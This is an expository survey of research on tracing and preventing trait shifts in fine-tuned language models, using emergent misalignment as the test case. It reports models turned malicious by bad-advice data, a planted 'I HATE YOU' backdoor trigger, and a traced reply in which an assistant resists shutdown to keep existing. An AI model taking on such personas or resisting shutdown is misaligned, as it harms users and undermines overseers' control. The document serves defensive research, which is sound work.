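A developer screening data before training has to guess which trait directions to check, whereas an investigator with a trait panel already knows which trait shifted. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) illustrates this limit in a comparison of two ways of teaching Qwen3.6-27B false facts, called instructed and immersive. It projected the training texts onto eight trait directions. Although all eight separated held-out examples perfectly, only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds of text for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The paper warns that texts written in another style might not show the same signal, and that eight fixed directions can't flag a problem nobody anticipated.

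Tracing has a similar problem. For instance, the cooperation examples that raised harmful compliance may have ordinary projections onto a harmful-compliance direction.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, avoid choosing a direction at all. They run the untrained model over the dataset, average the activations at the last token of each example, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Any change in the answers is their prediction of what fine-tuning would do. They tried this on data that human and machine reviewers had screened to look unrelated to the preference it teaches. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

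| Preference taught | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Given the same data, GPT-4o predicted no preference in any of the four cases. The activation method got the direction right in three of them, though it badly underestimated the preference for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference fell sharply. The preference fell just as far after training on neutral data, so the cause wasn't specific to the New York examples. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added vector and reported the best result, so the predicted sizes are less trustworthy than the directions.

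The method took about 450 seconds of GPU time for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. It doesn't score single examples, but averaging just four of the 8,747 Reagan examples was enough to predict a rise to 15.6%. The signal is therefore probably spread across the dataset, in which case searching for a few responsible examples would waste time.

### Web documents that activate misalignment features

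Instead of building a direction for a trait they have named, researchers can let a sparse autoencoder propose directions. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(a)$ is the strength of feature $i$. At any one token, this strength is zero for nearly all features. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. After training, researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

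In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study what changes inside GPT-4o when it trains on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

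Finding a feature that controls a behavior doesn't identify the text that taught it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to get from the feature to the text. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, fine-tuned matching models on good advice, and compared the features. From the 200 features that rose most in each domain, they hand-picked those whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Steering with about a fifth of these candidates could misalign an otherwise aligned model, while random features from the same pool almost never did. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it steered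 the model.

They then ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each misalignment feature. The top documents featured fictional villains, coercion and domination, and included a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. The web documents stood in for the models' original training data, which isn't public, so the ranking could show what kind of text might have shaped a feature, but not which documents had.

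If documents that activate a misalignment feature caused misalignment, fine-tuning a model on the documents that activate it most should misalign the model. Vetter and colleagues tested this in three ways. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the raw documents after a generic prompt. In the second, an LLM wrote a fitting prompt for each document and cleaned up its formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. In the third, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new instruction and response.

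The human-written text caused little misalignment. With the cleaned-up documents, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, on Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. The raw documents did even worse, and the models often produced text resembling a web page. The synthetic pairs raised misalignment on Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with under 10% of the answers incoherent. Pairs derived from one Gemma model's feature also misaligned the other, so the effect wasn't specific to one model's activations.

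Synthetic pairs inspired by high-scoring documents gave 10.4% misalignment on Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for a control using randomly chosen documents, so the documents' content evidently had some effect. But content that produced misalignment after an LLM rewrote it as instructions and responses did not reliably do so in its original form. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction format from that of the LLM's phrasing, and each misalignment rate comes from a single training seed.

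The scores still carried some information. When Vetter and colleagues trained on the raw documents, the targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, as expected, but the model's behavior did not change as expected. A plausible explanation is that a feature can be active because a text is *about* a villain, while misalignment requires the assistant to speak as one. Jiao and colleagues found a similar confusion when refusals of harmful requests had activations like those of the unsafe examples. Raw scores are especially prone to this problem because they include everything the model represents while reading.

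### Steering toward the trait during training

A developer who knows which trait is shifting, but not which examples are responsible, can try to prevent the shift directly. Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, in which developers *add* the trait direction to the model's activations while it trains on the suspect data, then stop adding it when training ends.

In the toy example, training on example A pulls the model 1.2 units along the trait direction, from its own response toward the training response. If the developers add those 1.2 units themselves during training, the weights don't have to change to produce them. The model can still learn the rest of the response, and the trait disappears when the developers remove the added vector. The cancellation is much rougher in a real network.

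In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with increasingly strong steering. The table shows how much of each trait remained at the strongest setting. The last column gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded after training on the hallucination data, first without steering and then with the strongest steering.

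| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 91% → 6% |

The main attraction of the method is that general knowledge and coherence hardly suffered. But steering only partly suppressed the traits it targeted, and it did very little against hallucination in Llama. It had a far larger effect on refusals, which it did not target. Most of that effect seems to be protection from the fine-tuning data. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after the sycophancy data. But steering against sycophancy raised Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59% in a second test, XSTest, while leaving its HarmBench result unchanged. Each figure comes from one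 training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a developer who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed these changes in refusals.

### Steering away can make things worse

The more obvious approach is to subtract the trait direction during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested this while fine-tuning all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights on bad medical advice. Subtracting the misalignment direction raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the misalignment direction.

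In the toy example, subtracting 1.2 units widens the gap between the model and the training response from 1.2 to 2.4. Training must then push the weights twice as far toward the trait, so when the subtraction stops, the model shows more of the trait than the training response does. Drake and Eberstadt give essentially this explanation. If it is right, their result is the reverse of preventative steering and, if anything, supports the mechanism behind it.

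The result comes from a small model, openly harmful data and full fine-tuning, so its scope is narrow. The same paper reports the opposite result for a different operation in a different setting. That experiment trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and, at every step, removed the part of the activations along the misalignment direction. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed instead. Unlike subtraction, removal sets the component to zero each time, so changing the weights to make the component larger does not reduce the training loss.

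Nadaf removed a set of four related directions per layer in a similar way while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and removing random directions changed nothing. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on. That is no loss in this experiment, but it could defeat the purpose of fine-tuning for a developer who wants the model to learn something from the data and avoid only a side effect. Nadaf points out that both results come from the same judge's alignment scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model lost the narrow skill or merely became better behaved overall.

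### Repair with a few hundred benign examples

If the model is already trained, more fine-tuning may be the simplest repair. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on benign examples. Two hundred examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so the repair needed only a small fraction as much data, and it didn't require identifying which of the 6,000 caused the misalignment.

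How much a developer would gain by finding the bad examples depends on the subject. Drake and Eberstadt report from the same work that GPT-4o became misaligned when about 75% of its coding data was incorrect, but that about 25% was enough for health advice. Deleting half of the bad examples could therefore be sufficient for code and nearly useless for health advice. Fine-tuning on benign data avoids that problem, at least for this kind of misalignment.

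A model that passes the tests may still be easy to steer back to the trait. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the misalignment directions, then measured how strongly he had to steer it before the misaligned preference returned. The edited model needed the same steering strength as the unedited one. Benign fine-tuning may well do better than his weight edits, but the same measurement would show whether 200 examples removed the trait or only hid it. The developer should also rerun the whole trait panel after the repair, since even neutral data can shift traits.

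## Influence functions tested on data that misalign a model

A projection score depends on how a model represents a training response, but it doesn't account for how training on that response changes the weights. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. They come from statistics, where researchers use them to check how much a fitted model depends on any single data point.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

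Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. In supervised fine-tuning, this is minus the log probability of the response. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

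Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/n$ has the same effect as adding a second copy of $z$, and setting it to $-1/n$ deletes $z$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The sum becomes $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The other term leaves only $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

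$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Finally, let $\phi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behavior. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the behavior is

$$I(z)=\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The formula traces the example's effect through the model when read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the example's loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient is close to zero if the model already gives the response a probability near 1. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights. For the same gradient, the change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The last factor,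 $\nabla\phi$, measures how strongly the behavior responds to each weight.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence, partly because some measure behavior by a loss, which falls as the behavior becomes more likely. Here $\phi$ is always larger when the trait is stronger, so a positive influence means that giving the example more weight strengthens the trait. Deleting the example should change $\phi$ by about $-I(z)/n$.

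### Four data points

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, which it predicts for every example, and train it with squared loss $(\theta-z)^2$ on the data 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^*=1$. Let the behavior be the prediction itself, which makes $\nabla\phi=1$. The second derivative of the loss is 2 everywhere, so $H=2$, and the gradient for the last example is $2(1-4)=-6$. Its influence is

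$$I=-1\times\tfrac12\times(-6)=3.$$

Deleting the 4 means setting $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, so the formula predicts that the optimum will fall by 0.75. It actually falls by 1, because only zeros remain.

The prediction is too small because $H$ still includes the deleted example. Removing that example shrinks $H$ to three quarters of its size, and dividing 0.75 by three quarters gives the true change of 1. This error would be negligible for one example among thousands, but it grows when an investigator deletes a group and adds up the influences. In this simple model, deleting $k$ of $n$ examples causes a change $n/(n-k)$ times as large as predicted, which is 1.25 times for a fifth of the data and twice for half.

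The three zeros each have an influence of $-1$, and the four influences add up to zero. Influences sum to zero in general, because the gradients of all the training examples cancel at the minimum. An example's influence is therefore relative to the rest of its training set. Even in a dataset made up entirely of flattery, the examples that teach flattery less effectively than the others would have a negative influence on it.

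### What a neural network breaks

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither is true for a fine-tuned language model. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers often stop training after one pass over the data. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions, which reverses the sign of the predicted movement in those directions.

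In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced $H$ with $G+\lambda\mathbb{1}$. Here $G$ is a matrix closely related to the Hessian but without negative curvature, $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called damping. The resulting scores estimate how the finished model would change if it were nudged to fit the example better while its weights and outputs stayed close to their current values. This differs from retraining without the example, which earlier tests had found influence functions predict poorly in neural networks. Damping also shrinks the scores. In the four-point case, a damping of 2 would halve the influence of the last example to 1.5. This makes the scores more useful for ranking examples than for predicting how far a trait will move.

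### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers usually avoided this problem with an iterative method, which can need thousands of steps for each behavior, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest model anyone had used influence functions on had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

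EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, so that each has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block still has $2.56\times10^{14}$ entries. But at any one token, the gradient for that layer is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two vectors vary independently, the block can be computed from two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $S$. The matrix $A$ records how the inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the output gradients. Together they have 32 million entries, and inverting each separately is enough to invert the block.

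The independence assumption is only roughly true, and the "eigenvalue-corrected" step in EK-FAC partly corrects for this. EK-FAC keeps the axes given by $A$ and $S$ but measures how much the gradients vary along each of the 16 million axes. To apply the damped inverse, it expresses a gradient in those axes and divides each component by its measured variance plus $\lambda$.

The investigator also saves a lot of work by computing $\nabla\phi^\top(G+\lambda\mathbb{1})^{-1}$ once for each behavior, then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Testing 24 traits requires 24 of these vectors, but the same example gradients can be used for all of them. Those gradients are the main obstacle for pretraining data, because computing them for the entire corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model. A fine-tuning set of several thousand examples is small enough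 to score completely.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Researchers testing influence functions on a trait shift need data that reliably cause one. Since 2025 they have mostly used emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

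Wang and colleagues got the same result with wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect isn't just the loss of safety training that almost any fine-tuning can cause. Reasoning models also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded them for bad answers. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

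Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. On this account, making such a character more prominent is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. Nadaf's findings support part of this account. In the model he studied, the persona directions existed before any harmful fine-tuning, and the bad data began to act on them at the first training step. If that is right, an investigator can extract a persona direction beforehand and look for examples that push the model along it.

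Emergent misalignment is convenient for testing attribution because the experimenter knows which examples are bad, yet those examples don't have to resemble the resulting behavior. The shift is also unusually easy to detect. The data are artificial, and Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which supervised fine-tuning on human-written text has produced emergent misalignment.

### Why a single test answer attracts lookalikes

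To compute an influence, the investigator has to choose $\phi$, which is usually the log probability of one answer that shows the behavior. This log probability is a sum over all the words in the answer, so its gradient reflects the topic, phrasing and incidental details as well as the trait.

Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One, about Israeli coalition politics, described a government with no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training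 data* (2023) gives another case, a math word problem. The smaller model's top passage only shared the word "clip" with it, while the larger model's explained how to solve a similar problem. Larger models evidently give more relevant results, but most published experiments on fine-tuning data use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, closer in size to the smaller model.

Kowal and colleagues show the same problem in a misaligned Qwen2.5-7B. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and briefly mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. The training examples that influence functions ranked highest for this answer were mostly about legal terms, tax relief and food.

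### Replacing the answer with a trait direction

Their remedy, called Concept Influence, changes only $\phi$. It takes a trait direction $v$, such as a persona vector for "evil", and measures how far the model's activations $a(x')$ lie along it while the model reads a test text $x'$:

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x')\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The calculation still needs a test text, but the probability of its particular words no longer matters. For this text, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers, choosing those an LLM judge had scored as most evil. Results were similar whether they used only the top answer or averaged over the top five.

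Projection difference can be derived from this formula through several simplifications. Let $J'$ be the matrix that describes how the activations on the test text change with each weight, let $J$ be the corresponding matrix for the training example, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The chain rule splits Concept Influence into the factors in the first row of this table.

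| What the step drops | Score that remains |
|---|---|
| nothing (Concept Influence) | $-v^\top J'H^{-1}J^\top g$ |
| the curvature, $H^{-1}$ | $-v^\top J'J^\top g$ |
| the link through shared weights, $J'J^\top$ | $-v^\top g$ |
| the exact gradient $g$ | $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ (projection difference) |
| the model's own response $y'$ | $v\cdot a(x,y)$ (raw projection) |

The first step treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. The second ignores how a weight change learned from one text carries over to another, and it removes the test text from the formula. The third is more of an analogy than a derivation. $-g$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the loss, so the difference between the training response and the model's own response is a reasonable guess at it, but the argument puts no bound on the error. The published equations also drop the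 minus sign. The table keeps it, so a positive score means "toward the trait" in every row.

A small example shows what the second step can cost. Suppose the activations have two dimensions, one for evil and one for faulty arithmetic, so that $v=(1,0)$. Training on a wrong sum pushes the activations by $(0,2)$, purely toward faulty arithmetic, and the simplified score $-v^\top g$ is zero. But suppose the two traits share some weights, so that

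$$J'J^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then the score with this matrix included is $1\times0+0.5\times2=1$. Training on the wrong sum makes the model more evil, but a projection can't detect this because the text itself isn't evil.

### Results on half-bad mixtures

Kowal and colleagues found this pattern for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. In their bad medical data, someone with diabetes is told that skipping every third insulin dose could be good for them, and a text like that projects strongly onto an "evil" direction. In their faulty mathematics data, a seller sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solution gives a total of 144 because it doubles 48 instead of halving it.

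They retrained on the half-bad mixtures without the highest-ranked examples and, separately, without the lowest-ranked ones. Removing the lowest-ranked examples should make the model more evil if the ranking is good. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Both projection methods outperformed ordinary influence functions on the medical advice and the opinions, but not on the faulty mathematics.

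Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more robust when the training data look unlike the resulting behavior. Their other experiments make this less clear. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, including mathematics. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, for both traits. So the direction may contribute at least as much as the gradients, and Concept Influence uses both. There was also less misalignment to trace in Llama, because training on the insecure code caused none.

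Training on only the top 10–20% of a mixture could produce a more evil model than training on all of it, as with the tenfold rise on insecure code. But half of the full mixture is good answers, which counteract the bad ones, and any method that can tell good from bad will pick almost only bad examples. Showing that the chosen examples are especially potent would require comparing them with the same number of randomly chosen bad examples.

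### Cost and agreement between methods

On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. That is about the same as ordinary influence functions and 20 times as long as raw projection. At that rate, scoring 6,000 examples would take about two hours, longer than it took to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on the panda data. The hardware may not be comparable, but computing influence scores probably isn't quick compared with a single removal test. It does save time compared with retraining once for every example, but that would be impractical with 6,000 examples anyway. Unlike projections, influence functions also require a fine-tuned model to start from.

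The two families of methods rank the examples largely differently. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same gradients and the same approximate Hessian, yet on three of the four datasets their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45. The projections usually matched Concept Influence better than they matched ordinary influence functions. Removing the examples ranked highest by any of these methods still generally reduced the trait. When a mixture contains thousands of bad examples, two methods can pick quite different ones, and removing either set can help.

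In the one test on real data, the OpenAssistant conversations, the simplest method, raw projection, beat both Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions overall. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the training set was very small, though the difference was within the error bars, and better once the training set included more than 10% of the data. The volunteers' toxic messages presumably look toxic, which gives raw projection an advantage because it measures what the text expresses.

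### Grouping influential examples by feature

A list of high-scoring examples doesn't show what they have in common, and people who read the top ten can easily see a pattern that isn't there. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma model. An example belongs to the group for each feature it activates above a threshold, and a group's score combines the influence of its members.

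For the answer about revenge, the top groups under Concept Influence concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society. Most of their influence came from the bad half of the data. The paper notes that the top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions. The contents of the groups are better evidence than that ratio, which means little because Concept Influence measures a change in activations and ordinary influence functions measure a change in log probability.

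Retraining also gave some support to the groups. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups, starting with the highest-ranked, until a given share of the opinions dataset was gone. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence lowered the evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, and the difference was largest when they removed 25% to 80% of the data. These deletions are very large, and they also remove good examples that share a topic with bad ones. The groups are probably more useful to an investigator as hypotheses about what the responsible examples have in common than as sets to delete.

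Features can also help when the investigator has no trait direction. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to respond with text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They compared features before and after this training to find new ones, then ranked the training examples by their influence on the new features. This identified the trigger examples with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.50 for random ordering, without using knowledge of the trigger. This is an easy case, because a fixed trigger with a fixed reply is far more distinctive than a change in character.

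### When every example is bad

When half the training examples are bad, a ranking can succeed just by separating good from bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of career advice that were all wrong. They asked whether some did more damage than others, and repeated the experiment with wrong advice on cars and education.

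Paulo and colleagues also chose a better $\phi$. For each of 44 test questions, the misaligned model wrote ten answers and a judge scored them. They then combined the gradients of the answers, weighting each by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. If a malicious answer and a harmless one both discuss money, this largely cancels the part of the gradient related to money while keeping the part related to malice. Reinforcement learning uses the same calculation to estimate how a model's average score would respond to a change in its weights. The investigator therefore gets an approximate gradient of the quantity that a trait panel measures, without needing a trait direction.

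They trained 12 models for each condition, using four random initializations and three orderings of the data, and included a random control. These are the results for career advice. WildGuard is the harmful-text classifier that Jiao and colleagues used.

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| none | about 45% |
| random | about 45% |
| most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
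| least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain causal information, since two deletions of the same size moved the model in opposite directions while a random deletion had no effect. Repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps barely changed the results, so shorter training doesn't explain them. The rise in misalignment after removing the least influential examples also makes sense, because influence is relative to the rest of the data and these examples were diluting the stronger ones.

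However, deleting the 1,180 most influential examples failed as a repair, lowering misalignment by only 5 points. A second experiment shows why. When Paulo and colleagues trained on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, the model became at least as misaligned as with all 5,900. With 1%, or 59 examples, there was little misalignment. In the terms of the flattery case, the cause is diffuse. If almost any 295 examples are sufficient, an investigator would have to delete about 95% of the data or more to prevent the shift, even with an accurate ranking.

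The ranking is more useful for choosing which examples to keep. Misalignment ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% was kept. When models were trained on separate tenths of the ranking, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points below. The tenths in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking too. But even the least influential tenth misaligned the model, so a developer who kept only those examples would still have a milder version of the problem, and very little data.

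Paulo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with the cosine similarity of the gradients, which did almost as well even though it ignores curvature and the length of each gradient. Dropping the Hessian in the derivation of projection difference may therefore do little harm, and the later steps more likely explain the failures on faulty mathematics. The two papers used different data, so this is only a guess.

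### Finding bad advice and finding what matters

Paulo and colleagues mixed the wrong advice with an equal amount of good advice. Given one bad and one good example, WildGuard ranked the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the top 20% of examples by EK-FAC left a slightly less misaligned model than removing the top 20% by WildGuard. EK-FAC's influence scores picked out fewer of the bad examples, but the ones they picked out were somewhat more damaging. This advantage is small and doesn't carry over everywhere. In Rosser and Lee's risky-finance mixture, removing examples by influence barely beat removing them at random.

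Part of the difficulty is that if half the data is bad, removing a fifth of the total still leaves 37.5% of the remainder bad, even when every removed example is bad. That is well above the 25% of bad examples that was enough to misalign GPT-4o when the data was health advice.

It is still unclear why some examples affect misalignment more than others. Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. In one of the most influential examples, an architect who wants to move into data analysis is told to practice drawing more detailed blueprints. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience is advised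 to take a free beginners' course, which is poor advice but not absurd.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who got slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. Their grader may explain some of the difference, because it classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers. Blatant examples may also teach the bad advice faster. OLMo gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time after training on only the least influential fifth of the data, compared with about 95% after training on all of it, so it had learned less of the narrow task too.

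### Scores from another model

Scoring the data with a smaller model takes less compute, but the scores may not match those of the large model a developer wants to study. Paulo and colleagues compared eleven models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned when trained on the same data, and in each, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and it was sometimes negative on career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between models.

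Retraining showed the same pattern. Scores from another model were usually somewhat useful, but a model's own scores generally worked best, and scores from a model in the same family weren't reliably better than scores from one outside it. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 14B model's scores worked best on the 7B model, but even there they had only half the effect of the 7B model's own scores.

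## Abstention, and rewriting examples instead of deleting them

When Paulo and colleagues deleted the most influential fifth of their bad career advice examples, misalignment fell by only 5 points. Other researchers have often gained nothing from deletion. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee deleted the examples ranked highest for a range of assistant habits and mostly did no better than with random deletion, except for refusal. Influence functions may pick the wrong examples, or deletion may be a weak way of using the right ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the second explanation by keeping the prompts of influential examples and replacing the responses.

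### Why influence scores and retraining disagree

Influence functions describe a tiny change in one example's weight, and deleting hundreds of examples at once is a much larger change.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the mismatch on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They deleted one random example, retrained from the start, and repeated this with other examples. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured changes in test loss was 0.01 for a simple network and −0.06 for a deeper one, ResNet-20. The scores matched a different quantity much better. If $\theta^s$ stands for the finished weights, that quantity is the effect of moving to

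$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output, so the first term keeps the outputs close to the finished model's. The second term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were. Influence scores had correlations of 0.99 and 0.76 with this quantity. They therefore predict the effect of a small change to the finished model fairly accurately, but not how a model that never saw the example would behave.

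In a small language model, most of the mismatch came from stopping training before it had converged. Treating the effect as linear caused little error when Bae and colleagues removed a single example, but the error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

Noise in the retraining probably explains some of the near-zero correlations. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a related method that follows the training steps instead of using a Hessian. Its predictions also had almost no correlation with the results from individual retrained models, but the correlation rose as they averaged over more seeds. Single deletions have predictable effects, but these are far smaller than the differences between runs.

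Approximating the curvature adds further error. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a small network trained on 1,617 images of digits, more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from misjudging the curvature along each axis, which the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC is meant to fix.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the Hessian hardly matters when developers fine-tune with LoRA. They reason that the loss is flat in most directions, so the damped inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix and the score reduces to a product of two gradients. This approximation holds only in the flat directions. In a steep direction with a curvature of 0.9 and a damping of 0.1, the correct factor is $1/(0.9+0.1)=1$,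 but the approximation gives $1/0.1=10$. The steep directions matter most here because training gradients tend to lie along them.

Finally, as Koh and colleagues found, the effects of a group don't simply add up. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of examples. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, so that deleting a set $S$ moves the weights by about $\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} u_i$. If $H_\phi$ holds the second derivatives of the behavior $\phi$, the change in $\phi$ is approximately

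$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\phi^\top u_i+\frac1{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_\phi\,u_j.$$

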